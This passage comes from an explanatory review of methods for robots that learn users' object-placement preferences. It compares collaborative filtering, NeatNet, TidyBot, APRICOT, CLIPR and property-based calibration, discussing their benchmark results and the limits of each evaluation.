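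Even these results may be too favourable. To get a larger table, the researchers made 50 partial copies of each participant's ratings, so 15 people became 750 columns. They don't say whether they removed a participant's other copies before predicting that participant's preferences. If they didn't, the system could have based its predictions on the participant's own ratings instead of those of similar people.

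The grocery survey was a harder test with far more people. Each person was asked about roughly 30 of 179 pairs of groceries and answered "no", "maybe" or "yes" to whether they would put the two on the same shelf. Given 20 of a person's answers, the system predicted the rest with an F-score of 0.63, compared with 0.45 when the average rating was used as the prediction. It needed eight answers to reach 0.60 when it chose questions from different clusters, and at least 12 when it chose them at random.

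Many of the errors were mild. With four known answers per person, the average error was above 0.25 for 80 of the 179 pairs, and with 16 or more, that fell to 21. Most wrong predictions confused "maybe" with "yes" or "no", and few confused "yes" with "no". However, the survey records "maybe" as 0.5, which is also what the system predicts when it has little idea what the user wants. Unlike COIL's separate probabilities for each option, the shelf robot's single number doesn't show whether a user has no strong preference or the robot just doesn't know it.

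For objects missing from the table, the shop hierarchies worked well when they contained a close relative. When the researchers hid every rating for one toy at a time, the robot chose the right box for that toy 83% of the time. For groceries, the average F-score was 0.61, close to the result for familiar items, although in this test the system knew nearly all of each person's other answers. It made no prediction for a flashlight among the toys, or for bread and candy among the groceries, because the hierarchies didn't relate them to any rated object. Asking the person about these objects is better than guessing.

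Finally, 15 people arranged 17 groceries on up to six shelves. In each of 25 runs, the researchers set up one person's shelves, removed two items at random and had a robot put them back. The robot chose the correct shelf for 41 of the 50 items (82%). It identified the items by markers attached to them, so the result measures its predictions and not its ability to recognize objects.

Under COIL's values, an error rate of 18% carries an average penalty of 18 per object, slightly less than the 20 for asking. Fifty objects are too few to tell whether the true error rate is above or below 20%, where the two penalties would be equal. The robot's task was also easier because 15 of the 17 items were already in place. When the same group had people complete a stranger's arrangement, they misplaced more objects, but they started with half-finished shelves.

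### Where pairs and averages break down

Other people's ratings help only if the new user's tastes are a mixture of theirs. In the example above, suppose a user keeps tea with the sugar and sugar with the flour, perhaps because everything sweet or for baking shares a shelf. The data contain no such pattern, since people who do one tend not to do the other. If b(user) stays at zero, the best compromise is t = 0.1, and the prediction for coffee and honey is 0.57, almost the average, so the robot has learned very little from the two answers.

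The outcome is worse if b(user) can change, because the program can then fit both answers by treating the user as someone who puts nearly everything together. It then predicts a high rating for coffee and honey and for most other pairs. More answers would correct this, but the system still has only three numbers and b(user) to describe a person, and these can't capture a habit that few others share, such as keeping the rice with the cat food. The robot can follow such a habit where it has seen it, but can't tell what else it implies.

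Ratings for pairs of objects can't describe some arrangements. Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova (2023), in *ConSOR*, tested a tidying model on four ways of organising objects, including one where each container gets one object of each type, as when someone packs lunch boxes. With two boxes, each apple shares a box with one sandwich but not the other, so neither 0 nor 1 is the right rating for apples and sandwiches.

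Ramachandruni and colleagues also object that the shelf robot has to know in advance what kind of organisation the user wants, such as grouping by class or by use. This seems too strong for the 2015 system, which takes its ratings from the objects already on the shelves, but it does rely on other users having sorted in a similar way.

The ratings are also for whole classes of objects, so the robot can't record that the blue mug belongs with the pens and the red one with the plates. It can separate mugs from plates for a user who wants that, which COIL's category rule can't do. But like COIL, it assumes that two mugs belong together.

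### NeatNet and the user vector

In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) wanted a robot that could lay a table or tidy a desk, tasks that require more than grouping objects. Their system, NeatNet, predicts coordinates for each object, so the preference parameters are positions instead of bins. It learns from scenes that people have tidied and represents each person as a short list of numbers, called the user vector.

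NeatNet represents a tidied scene as a graph. Each object is a node that holds its position and a description of what it is, and every node is connected to every other. A neural network called the encoder learns how much weight to give each connection, since the place of a knife may depend more on the plate than on the cup. It then combines the nodes into the user vector. If the user has tidied several scenes, NeatNet averages their vectors. A second network, the decoder, takes the user vector and a set of objects and predicts where this user would put each one.

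The two networks train together as a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. Training reduces the sum of two terms:

loss = squared error of the predicted positions + β × distance of the user's distribution from a standard normal distribution

The first term rewards the networks for reproducing the scene. Because the user vector is too short to store every position, the encoder does best by storing facts that affect many objects, such as whether the user is left-handed. When Kapelyukh and Johns limited the vector to two numbers and plotted it for the dining table, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

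The second term concerns uncertainty. The encoder produces a mean and a variance for the user vector, and training draws a random vector from that range. The term pulls every user's range towards a common centre, with a strength set by β. Kapelyukh and Johns used a smaller β for the dining table and desk than for abstract scenes, to leave more room for individual tastes. After training, NeatNet uses only the mean and discards the variance, which a robot could have used to detect when it had too little information about a user and should ask.

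NeatNet uses word embeddings instead of COIL's category list. An embedding is a list of numbers for a word, and words that appear in similar contexts, such as "pen" and "pencil" or "salt" and "pepper", have similar lists. The embeddings come from FastText, a language tool trained on web text containing over 600 billion words and word parts. Further layers, trained with the rest of NeatNet, extract the features of these lists that help to predict positions. Nobody has to define a category or find a shop that sells the object, but the robot needs the object's name.

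### What eight people thought of NeatNet

Kapelyukh and Johns recruited 75 people through social media, who each spent about five minutes arranging objects in a browser. The scenes were a dining table, an office desk and two abstract ones made of coloured shapes. NeatNet trained on arrangements from 67 participants, and the other eight scored the arrangements it produced from 0 (completely untidy) to 10 (perfectly tidy).

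| Task | NeatNet | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a scene the user had tidied | 8.76 | The user's own arrangement: 8.51; NeatNet with a neutral user vector: 3.63 |
| Arrange an abstract scene after seeing the other one | 9.65 | Copying from the three most similar objects: 6.94; copying a random person: 5.88 |
| Place an unseen box in an abstract scene | 8.10 | Beside the most similar object: 5.78; weighted average of the three most similar: 4.22 |
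| Place an unseen laptop on the desk | 9.16 | Beside the most similar object: 1.70; weighted average of the three most similar: 7.80 |

With only eight judges, the gap between 8.76 and 8.51 means little, but the gap to 3.63 is large. The user vector clearly matters.

NeatNet's score for transfer between abstract scenes is less impressive than it looks, because participants had to form two lines, either by shape or by colour, and NeatNet needed to carry over little more than that one choice. Copying a random person scored 5.88, about what one would expect if that person made the same choice as the participant half the time.

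A further test shows more clearly what the user vector adds. The researchers hid the position of one object on the dining table from NeatNet and measured how far its guess was from the real position. For the fork, the average error was 1.2 cm, against 15.1 cm when using the average position among the other users. If some people put the fork on the left and others on the right, the average falls between the two, where nobody wants the fork. NeatNet can infer the correct side from the other objects on the table. For the plate, the average position was slightly better than NeatNet's guess, with an error of 1.6 cm against 2.0 cm, presumably because nearly everyone puts the plate in the same place.

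### When the name misleads

Word similarity can be a poor guide to where an object belongs. By this measure, the object closest to the laptop was the desktop computer, which stood under the desk. A method that put the laptop beside it scored 1.70. COIL does something close to this when it copies an answer within a category, except that the category here has two members. Averaging over three similar objects raised the score to 7.80, because some of the other objects similar to the laptop were on top of the desk. All eight test users ranked NeatNet's position higher still.

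This result is promising, but it covers only one object on one desk. The unseen box adds no evidence about words, because NeatNet described the abstract shapes by size, colour and form. Kapelyukh and Johns didn't test a name with two meanings. FastText has one embedding per word, so a robot that labels both drinking glasses and reading glasses as "glasses" would give NeatNet the same description for both. Kapelyukh and Johns suggest describing objects by appearance instead, since teacups look like mugs and people keep them in similar places. That would distinguish the two kinds of glasses, but it wouldn't distinguish the mug that holds pens from a mug used for drinking.

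The limit is stricter for two objects with the same name. For each object, the decoder receives only its description and the user vector, so if two mugs have the same description, it must predict exactly the same position for both, which would put one mug inside the other. A working robot would need some way to tell them apart before it could place them side by side, let alone keep one of them on the desk.

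NeatNet may also treat a user's unusual habits as errors. Some test users preferred its version of a scene to their own, which Kapelyukh and Johns attribute to NeatNet correcting small inaccuracies with what it had learned from other people. This helps when a fork is crooked by accident. But if a user deliberately keeps a cup at the far end of the table, and none of the 67 training users had a similar habit, NeatNet may move the cup too, because both placements differ from what other people do. A robot that copied the user's own arrangement would leave the cup where it was, and that method scored almost as well on average.

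### A retest with 72 people

*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* compares both systems with newer ones on its arrangements of pantries, fridges and other storage. Each system had to complete one of a user's six arrangements. Most could learn from the other five, but ConSOR was given only the objects already in place, and the weakest language-model method used just one earlier arrangement. The table shows how often each system put an object on the exact surface the user had chosen, in types of environment it could have trained on.

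| Method | Correct placements |
|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering from Abdo and colleagues | 28% |
| NeatNet | 28% |
| ConSOR | 37% |
| Three methods built on large language models | 44%, 53% and 59% |

Part of the explanation is a shortage of data. NeatNet had to learn each environment separately, and with 72 users spread over 15 environments, it had only about four other people to learn from in each, compared with 67 in the original study. The collaborative filtering could train across environments and still did no better. The study attributes this to the method's reliance on similarity between pairs of objects, which misses the wider context of a scene.

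The version of collaborative filtering in this test also ignored the objects already in place in the sixth arrangement, which had been the shelf robot's main evidence when it got 82% right. It used only the five earlier arrangements. Where several shelves are identical, a system can also group the objects as the user did and still lose marks for choosing the wrong shelf. The score of 28% is therefore better evidence of how badly the method carries over to a new task than of the quality of its groupings.

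The need for data from each home or room is harder to avoid. Brawner and Littman, in *Learning User’s Preferred Household Organization via Collaborative Filtering Methods*, point out that a robot can't directly transfer what it learns in one household to another, because homes differ in layout, schedules and occupants. Their method combines earlier arrangements with the current one, but it scored only 23% in the retest, where it had the same shortage of data as NeatNet.

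A robot may not need data from other people's homes if it has watched its own user for long enough. The small model in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* learns only from one user's earlier arrangements of one environment. Like NeatNet, it gives each object a list of numbers, but it learns these from scratch, based on which objects the user puts together and where. With five arrangements per user, it placed 59% of the objects correctly on the same benchmark, matching the best language-model method. An unusual user is no problem for such a model because it doesn't rely on other people's arrangements.

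But the small model has no information about new kinds of object. Its numbers for a teapot are meaningful only if the user has put a teapot away before, because it uses neither the meaning of the word "teapot" nor data on where other people keep theirs. The study's second benchmark draws on 581 kinds of object instead of 93, with at most 20 in any arrangement, so five arrangements leave most kinds unseen. There, the small model correctly placed only 17% of the objects that belonged somewhere, compared with 30% for a language-model method. The rooms also had more furniture, and a language model invented the users, so unfamiliar objects may not explain the whole difference.

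## TidyBot and CLIPR: preferences written as rules in words

A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, has some information about teapots even if the user has never put one away. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to turn a few example placements into a rule in plain English. The rule defines groups of objects and assigns each group to a receptacle, whereas COIL's designers had to decide in advance which objects count as alike.

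### How TidyBot writes a rule

The user starts by telling the robot, in text, where a few objects go. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. TidyBot writes these placements as lines of code and begins a comment summarising them. The language model completes the comment: "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet."

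TidyBot then gives the model this summary and a list of new objects, and the model fills in a receptacle for each one. The table compares TidyBot's placements with those of a robot that puts each new garment where most garments of that type went.

| New object | Using the summary | Sharing by type |
|---|---|---|
| Black socks | Closet | Drawer |
| White shirt | Drawer | Closet |
| Navy socks | Closet | Drawer |
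| Beige shirt | Drawer | Closet |

If the user sorts by colour, sharing by type gets all four wrong. Under COIL's category rule, the answer about the yellow shirt would put all the clothes in the drawer, which is right for only two of the four. Yet this user follows a strict rule without exceptions. Like the rule of the person with a breakfast shelf and a dinner shelf, it doesn't match the obvious categories.

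The useful categories can also change with the preference. TidyBot learns whether the user wants an object placed gently or tossed. For the same four garments, it summarised this preference as "Pick and place shirts, pick and toss socks." It therefore uses colour to decide where a garment goes, but type to decide whether to place or toss it. COIL's conveyor test used one set of categories to choose both the bin and the grasp.

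To apply a rule, the robot has to recognise the groups in it. TidyBot takes phrases such as "light-colored clothing" from the summary and passes them to CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. In 222 photos from the robot's camera, CLIP chose the right group 95.5% of the time, but it was right only 70.7% of the time when choosing among the names of all the objects in the scene. Broad groups are easier because there are only two to five of them. However, CLIP always chooses one of the phrases it receives, so TidyBot could mistake a white envelope for light-coloured clothing and put it in the drawer.

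### A benchmark for sharing rules

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five receptacles. For each receptacle, the robot gets two example placements and has to predict two more for unseen objects, which makes 672 predictions in total. The language model was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.

Three of the competing methods work much like propagation. They find the example object most similar to the new one and choose the same receptacle. To measure similarity, one counts the steps between two words in the WordNet hierarchy, another compares embeddings from RoBERTa, an older language model, and the third compares embeddings from CLIP.

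| Method | Unseen objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Language model with no information about the user | 45.6% |
| Copy from the nearest object in WordNet | 67.5% |
| Copy from the nearest RoBERTa embedding | 77.8% |
| Language model with the examples but no summary | 78.5% |
| Copy from the nearest CLIP embedding | 83.7% |
| Language model's summary | 91.2% |
| Human-written summary, applied by the language model | 97.5% |

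Under COIL's values, the average penalty per object for copying a preference would be about 32 with WordNet, about 16 with CLIP and about 9 with the summary. The WordNet penalty would be high enough that asking would be better.

The language model also did much better when it summarized the examples first than when it worked directly from them. In the clothes example, the model without a summary put the black and navy socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet, as sharing by type would.

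Wu and colleagues also break the results down by the kind of sorting. "Function" covers rules such as separating winter clothes from summer clothes. "Subcategory" covers rules that put one kind of object somewhere different from the rest of its category, such as shirts on the sofa and other clothes in the closet.

| Sorting criterion | Scenarios | WordNet | CLIP | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 86 | 69.1% | 84.6% | 91.0% |
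| Attribute, such as material | 27 | 59.8% | 79.8% | 85.6% |
| Function | 24 | 61.4% | 85.5% | 93.9% |
| Subcategory | 31 | 71.3% | 84.7% | 90.1% |
| Several categories in one place | 17 | 74.1% | 87.9% | 93.5% |

Many scenarios appear in more than one row, so the figures for attributes and functions include scenarios that partly depend on categories. Calculated from the overall averages, the scores for the ten scenarios that don't involve sorting by category at all are about 54% for WordNet, 76% for CLIP and 93% for the summary. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but these scores are the clearest sign in the data that a verbal rule can capture the preferences of a user who ignores categories, which copying from a similar object often fails to do.

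Wu and colleagues created the scenarios themselves, so the 86 out of 96 reflects what they chose to include and isn't evidence that people usually sort by category. The imaginary users are also very orderly. Human-written summaries lead to 97.5% correct placements, so hardly any object departs from a rule that someone can write down. Each object also has a single correct place, a simplification that *LLM-enhanced Scene Graph Learning for Household Rearrangement* (2024) points out.

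In a separate study, 40 people from the researchers' institutions compared placements based on the summaries with placements based on CLIP embeddings. They preferred the summaries' placements 46.9% of the time and CLIP's 19.1%, and otherwise had no preference. The difference was largest for sorting by function, where copying a similar object's placement can put dress trousers with sweatpants. Participants judged whether placements fitted the examples, not whether they would sort their own things that way.

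A real robot put away 85% of the objects in eight test scenes, over 240 attempts. It failed when it overlooked an object, misidentified it or didn't handle it properly. Once the robot had identified an object's group, the language model chose the right receptacle every time, so the rules caused none of the failures.

### What a summary leaves out

TidyBot placed 91.8% of the example objects correctly, almost the same rate as for unseen objects. The user had already said where every example object goes, but the robot still misplaced some because it used only the summary, which had lost some of the details. COIL extends answers too far, but it keeps the user's answer for the object it asked about.

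This could easily happen to the blue mug that holds pens. Suppose the user says the red mug and a plate go in bin A, and the blue mug and a stapler go in bin B. A model might summarise this as "kitchen things in bin A, office things in bin B". The robot would then put the blue mug in bin A, even though the user said it goes in bin B. A simple remedy is to keep the examples and use the rule only for objects the user hasn't mentioned.

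Summaries can also be too narrow. According to Wu and colleagues, the most common failure is a summary that only lists the example objects. An earlier version of the model, text-davinci-002, did this more often, and its accuracy fell from 84.1% on the examples to 75.7% on new objects. Sometimes the model also merged receptacles, so that "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" became "drawers".

A summary can also fit every example and still be the wrong rule. In the clothes example, a rule that puts dark shirts in the closet and all other clothes in the drawer fits the four garments equally well. Both this rule and TidyBot's put the white and beige shirts in the drawer, but only this one puts the black and navy socks there. TidyBot writes down one rule and doesn't record that another also fit.

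Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, address this by keeping several candidate rules and asking the user yes-or-no questions to choose between them. A language model writes candidates that fit the demonstrations, and each starts with the same probability. The robot then looks for the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the rules now − expected uncertainty after the answer

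With two equally likely rules, the uncertainty is one bit. Asking whether black socks go in the closet removes all of it if the user answers reliably. Asking about a white shirt removes none, because the answer is the same under both rules. APRICOT also stops asking once it has a plan that works well under all the rules still plausible. If the laundry contains only white and beige shirts, APRICOT doesn't need to ask.

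This applies the Bayesian updating from the red mug example to rules instead of bins. One answer can change the predictions for many objects, but only if the candidate rules connect those objects. In 100 test cases with a simulated user, APRICOT asked 2.15 questions on average and found a preference equivalent to the true one 58% of the time, more often than the methods it was compared with. That score is for whole preferences, so it isn't comparable with TidyBot's score for individual objects. Wang and colleagues also assume that the candidates include the true preference or one that leads to equally good plans. If they include neither, the user's answers can't lead the robot to one.

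### Rules for real people's shelves

TidyBot did much worse with arrangements by real people. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* tested a version of it on the same arrangements from 72 people that it used to retest NeatNet and the shelf robot. This version placed 44% of objects correctly, which was better than either of those systems but less than half of TidyBot's score on its own benchmark.

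Part of the reason is that this version wrote its rule from only one of the five available arrangements, chosen at random, and ignored the objects already on the shelves. It scored only 46% in environments with different kinds of surface, so interchangeable shelves can't fully explain the result. The real users were also less consistent than the artificial users in the study's fridge comparison, whose rules resembled TidyBot's sorting criteria.

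The study's own method, ContextSortLM, also writes rules, but it allows for people who don't always use the same place. It summarises each of the five arrangements separately and then merges the results into one list, which can give several acceptable places for the same kind of object. This raised the score to 59%. The merged list can still include accidents. If someone once left a coffee mug in the fridge, the list can give the fridge as a place for mugs.

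The small model in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* represents preferences as numbers that people can't read, and it matched that 59%, so rules in words had no advantage in accuracy here. Passing the 23% of objects it was least certain about to a language model raised accuracy only to 61%. On the study's second benchmark, where some objects should stay unplaced, help from a language model raised accuracy from 17% to 25% for objects that belonged somewhere. But it also made the system worse at leaving the others alone, so the overall score rose only from 38% to 39%.

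### CLIPR: asking first and revising later

TidyBot never checks its rule with the user. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Alina Hyk and Sandhya Saisubramanian present CLIPR, which asks about the user's preferences and keeps testing the rules it writes.

CLIPR starts with example requests and possible actions, but not which actions the user prefers. A language model looks for differences between the options that the conversation hasn't covered yet. If a user might ask for a drink and the options include iced tea and hot coffee, it asks about temperature. When the model judges that it has enough information, or reaches its limit on questions, it writes a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

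CLIPR then applies the rules in batches and records how many decisions in each batch were right. It looks for a problem if accuracy in the latest batch is unusually low:

average accuracy − latest accuracy > 1.5 × standard deviation

Suppose four batches score 90%, 80%, 90% and 80%, and the next scores 60%. The average of all five is 80% and the standard deviation is about 11 points, so the threshold is about 16 points below average. The latest batch is 20 points below average, so the language model considers whether the rules have a gap, what to ask the user and whether to revise the rules.

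Finally, CLIPR tests the revised rules on decisions it has already made, and accepts them only if they are at least as accurate as the current rules. For example, a robot has put 16 of 20 objects in the right place, but not the blue mug. The user explains that this mug belongs with the pens. If the model turns this into "mugs go with the pens", the new rule fixes the blue mug but misplaces three other mugs that had been in the right place. That leaves 14 correct, so CLIPR rejects the rule. It would accept "the blue mug goes with the pens", which gets 17 right.

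This is a sensible safeguard against extending a correction too far, and COIL has nothing like it. But the test uses decisions made under the latest rules, so if those decisions involved no other mugs, the broad revision would also score 17 and pass.

The check for unusual batches has a weakness too, because it detects a fall in accuracy rather than low accuracy. If a rule has been wrong about one kitchen object in ten from the start, accuracy doesn't fall, so CLIPR may never ask about it.

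Hyk and Saisubramanian state three assumptions:

- The user's preferences stay the same while the system is in use.
- A small set of example requests is available in advance, and these requests involve the preferences that matter.
- The user gives feedback on every decision, either accepting it or naming the preferred option.

The last is the most demanding in a kitchen, because the user would have to check everything the robot puts away. It would let COIL learn about mistakes it made with full confidence. But if checking an object took a quarter of the effort of answering a question, checking 60 objects would take as much effort as answering 15 questions. The main experiments used stored answers as feedback, so they don't show whether people would put up with this.

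### CLIPR against TidyBot

Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with TidyBot and other methods on three sets of decisions. AmbiK contains ambiguous kitchen requests, such as one that doesn't specify whether to use a ceramic or a plastic plate. In the mobile manipulation set, a robot fetches items such as drinks and snacks. The third set, Housekeep, is the only one about where objects belong. The scores are averages over several language models from Anthropic and OpenAI, all much newer than the model used in the original TidyBot.

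| Method | AmbiK | Housekeep | Mobile manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |
| TidyBot | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Examples with answers, no summary | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| No information about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |

CLIPR could ask up to ten questions and received feedback as it went along, whereas TidyBot had only ten or eleven examples with their answers. CLIPR's lead over TidyBot therefore doesn't show that it writes better rules from the same information. The difference matters in the mobile manipulation set, where the artificial user ranks Coke above Pepsi, Pepsi above Sprite, and orange soda last. An example in which the user takes Coke doesn't reveal the order of the other drinks, but a single question can reveal the whole ranking. TidyBot's examples gave it almost no advantage over knowing nothing about the user.

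The third row casts some doubt on TidyBot's main idea, that summarising the examples improves accuracy. In 2023, summarising raised accuracy from 78.5% to 91.2%. With the newer models, using the examples directly worked better than summarising them on AmbiK and Housekeep, and only slightly worse on the mobile manipulation set. Summarising may have helped the older model more than it helps newer ones, but the evidence is inconclusive because the tasks are different and scores varied a lot between language models.

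CLIPR can also recover when it starts with no rules or with rules that are the opposite of what the user wants. Hyk and Saisubramanian found that, in both cases, feedback produced a statistically significant improvement on all three sets compared with leaving the rules unchanged. In another experiment, a simulated user gave misleading answers to CLIPR's questions, and the revision test accepted only 8 of the 33 revisions the model proposed. This safeguard works because feedback on individual decisions exposes the misleading answers. If that feedback were misleading too, CLIPR would have nothing reliable to compare the rules with.

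### An artificial user made from averages

Housekeep was difficult for all of the methods, and part of the reason may be the artificial user. Kant and colleagues created Housekeep to test whether a robot could use common sense to tidy a house. They used RoBERTa to fill in the blank in sentences about where people usually put an object, then ranked the receptacles in a room by its answers. On a scale where 1 means that every suitable receptacle ranks above every unsuitable one, RoBERTa scored 0.42 for unfamiliar objects, while a random order scored 0.46. After further training on people's judgements about other objects, a system using RoBERTa's embeddings scored 0.81.

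That test counts a receptacle as suitable if most annotators accepted it, so several answers can be right. To test personal preferences, Hyk and Saisubramanian merged the annotations for four homes into one artificial user. For each kind of object, this user prefers the kind of receptacle that annotators accepted most often. Each question offered the preferred receptacle and seven others, up to four of which annotators had also accepted, but only the preferred one counted as correct.

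This procedure can produce an artificial user whose habits no short rule describes. Suppose annotators accepted the top cabinet 41 times for pans and 39 times for pots, and the counter 39 times for pans and 41 times for pots. They treated pots and pans almost identically, but the artificial user keeps pans in the cabinet and pots on the counter. A rule that puts all cookware in one place will be wrong for either pots or pans, and asking the user questions can't reveal a reason for the difference because the user has none.

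The users in the other two sets have more regular preferences. Hyk and Saisubramanian built the AmbiK user mainly from 57 written rules, and the mobile manipulation user from fixed rankings. Compared with having no information about the user, CLIPR brought an improvement of 33 points on AmbiK and 36 on the mobile manipulation set, but only 20 on Housekeep. The smaller gain is consistent with the Housekeep user being harder to describe in rules.

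The low scores could have other explanations. Housekeep has many objects, and ten questions can cover only a few of them. A model with excellent common sense would still often choose a receptacle that annotators accepted but the artificial user didn't prefer. Simple counts also favour receptacles that are common in the four homes, which could send many objects to the same few places and make the user *easier* to describe. Hyk and Saisubramanian could test whether the artificial users' preferences are irregular by measuring how often similar objects share a preferred receptacle. They say their artificial users don't show what real people want, so the low scores are not evidence that real households are this irregular.

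### What a user can see in a rule

A user can read and correct a rule in words, which is impossible with NeatNet's user vector. In an excerpt from CLIPR's user study, someone says to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and the resulting rule is to avoid it after lunch. A person who has lunch at noon and coffee at one would notice the mistake immediately, and correcting that one line would change every later decision about coffee. A user could also spot that a rule referred to two drawers only as "drawers", or that the robot was sorting clothes by colour when they had meant to sort by type.

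In that study, 30 people aged 18 to 30 answered questions about their preferences in the kitchen and then assessed the system's decisions. All but one agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. They also found that CLIPR took less effort and was less frustrating than the two competing methods. One of these, GATE, asks similar questions but keeps the conversation itself instead of writing rules from it. CLIPR was right in 84.0% of situations similar to its training examples, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In less familiar situations, the gap was two percentage points, 87.3% against 85.3%.

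Almost everyone approved of the rules, yet around one in seven decisions was wrong. The language model may have misapplied some good rules, but people may also have approved of rules that had gaps. For example, someone can sincerely agree that they prefer healthy snacks without thinking of the biscuits they have with their tea.

A rule that is too broad is especially easy to approve. "Kitchen things go in bin A" sounds right to the owner of the blue mug because it is right for nearly everything in the kitchen, and nothing in the wording reminds them of the exception. The wording also doesn't show how much evidence supports the rule, since it would be the same after one answer about a mug as after thirty answers about different objects. That is a problem for a planner like COIL's, which needs a probability to decide whether to ask.

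It could help if the robot showed the user what the rule would do, by listing the objects it is about to move, including the blue mug, below "kitchen things go in bin A". In TidyBot's 40-person study, participants who saw two sets of placements side by side chose the more accurate set 82% of the time, and most of the remaining answers were ties. They were judging by someone else's examples, so owners looking at their own belongings might do better. But a list of 60 objects takes time to read, and a user who skims it could still miss the mug.

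## Preferences that follow a property such as sharpness

TidyBot can write a rule about an attribute, such as light-coloured clothes, if the user's examples suggest one. Designers can also describe every object by its properties from the start and attach preferences to those properties. This suits preferences that apply across categories. Suppose a user tells the robot to keep a kitchen knife at arm's length from people. If the robot applied that preference to all kitchen items, it would also keep spoons at arm's length, which would slow it down. It could still carry scissors close enough to injure someone, because they are classed as office items.

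### Corrections that carry over by property

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, taught a robot arm how to carry things at a grocery checkout. They described each object by yes-or-no properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. The robot scored each possible path using a separate set of weights for each pair of properties, one from the object in its gripper and one from a nearby object. These weights determined how much the distance between the two objects mattered and whether the robot could carry one over the other.

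The user didn't have to demonstrate a perfect path. They either picked a better one from a list or moved the arm by hand at a point where it went wrong, and the robot then adjusted its weights:

new weights = old weights + features of the user's path − features of the robot's path

Because the weights apply to properties such as sharpness, correcting the path of a knife near a vase also changes how the robot carries scissors past a wine glass.

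But a single correction doesn't show which property the user was worried about. Suppose the robot carries a china mug of hot coffee over a laptop, and the user moves the path to one side. The mug counts as hot, fragile and liquid, and the laptop as fragile and electronic, so the correction changes the weights for all six pairs of properties by the same amount. An empty glass shares two of those pairs because it is fragile, and a plastic cup of cold water shares two others because it is liquid. The robot will now avoid the laptop equally when carrying either one, although only the water could ruin the laptop. The robot needs further corrections to treat the glass and the cup differently.

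Sharing preferences by property helped with new tasks. When the object, the surroundings or both were new, a robot with feedback from similar tasks ranked paths better at first than one without, though the difference nearly disappeared after more feedback. In a user study, five people made about five corrections per task, which took them five and a half minutes on average. Jain and colleagues assumed that the robot already had information about which objects were sharp or fragile.

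### Distance that depends on sharpness

In that system an object is either sharp or not. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) presents a method in which the effect of a property can vary by degree. The method starts with features, numbers from 0 to 1 that describe the robot's situation, such as the distance between its hand and a person. A calibrated feature is one of these numbers rescaled to fit the context, such as what the robot is holding.

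These made-up values show how calibration could work for the distance from a person, where 1 means that the robot fully respects the user's wishes about distance:

| Utensil in the robot's hand | Close to the person | Halfway | Far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon (sharpness 0) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Knife (sharpness 1) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The robot then chooses its behaviour by a total score, called the reward, which adds up the calibrated features with a weight for each:

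reward = θ₁ × calibrated distance from the person + θ₂ × calibrated distance from the stove + θ₃ × calibrated pointing direction

If θ₁ is 1, moving from far away to close lowers the reward by 0.2 with the spoon and by 1 with the knife. A user in a bigger hurry might have a θ₁ of 0.5, which halves both losses, but the loss with the knife is still five times the loss with the spoon. The robot can therefore learn a new trade-off between speed and safety without relearning what sharpness does. If it then picks up scissors with a sharpness of 0.9, it will treat them much like the knife, without asking about scissors. COIL can't do this because its similarity test is all-or-nothing.

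To learn the calibration, the robot shows the user two situations and asks in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the person, given the context. The user picks one or says that they are equal. A small neural network gives each situation a value, and the model turns the values into a probability for the user's choice:

P(user picks situation 1) = exp(value 1) / (exp(value 1) + exp(value 2))

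If the network gives a spoon halfway to the person a value of 3 and a knife at the same distance a value of 1, the predicted probability that the user picks the spoon is about 0.88. If the user picks the knife, training moves the two values towards each other. An answer of "equal" also brings them together, and counts ten times as much as a choice of one object. The robot learns from such answers when a property makes no difference, such as when any distance from a cold stove is fine. After training, the program rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

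The network also receives 23 numbers that describe the whole scene, including positions, the stove's heat and the utensil's sharpness. Nothing in the input marks which numbers matter, so the network has to learn this from the answers.

### Tests with simulated users

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. They compared it with a method that learns one shared description of the scene from the preferences of several users or tasks. Both methods started with the same number of answers, 100 if context affected one feature and 300 if it affected all three. The robot then learned new weights from a few ordinary comparisons, in which the simulated user said which of two situations they preferred overall. The table shows how often the robot correctly predicted further choices after five comparisons in the utensil setting.

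| Features that context affects | Calibrated features | Best competing version |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the stove | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| Distance from the person | 82.7% | 69.1% |
| Pointing direction | 80.2% | 74.3% |
| All three | 79.3% | 75.4% |

The method's lead was smallest when context affected every feature. In the other rows, the researchers told their own method which feature to calibrate, so all 100 answers went to that feature. The simulated users also fitted the method well, because their preferences were weighted sums of calibrated features. Separating what sharpness does from how much the user cares about distance helps if people's preferences have this structure, but the results don't establish that they do.

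With randomly chosen questions, the network also didn't fully learn that distance stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty, presumably because few of the random situations had a completely cold stove.

### What twelve people wanted

In the user study, 12 people aged 22 to 65 each answered 100 questions about distance from a person and 100 about distance from the stove, for a simulated robot holding a knife, fork, spatula or spoon. Participants then looked at maps of what the robot had learned from 0, 25, 50 or 100 of their answers, without being told which was which, and rated how well each map matched their wishes.

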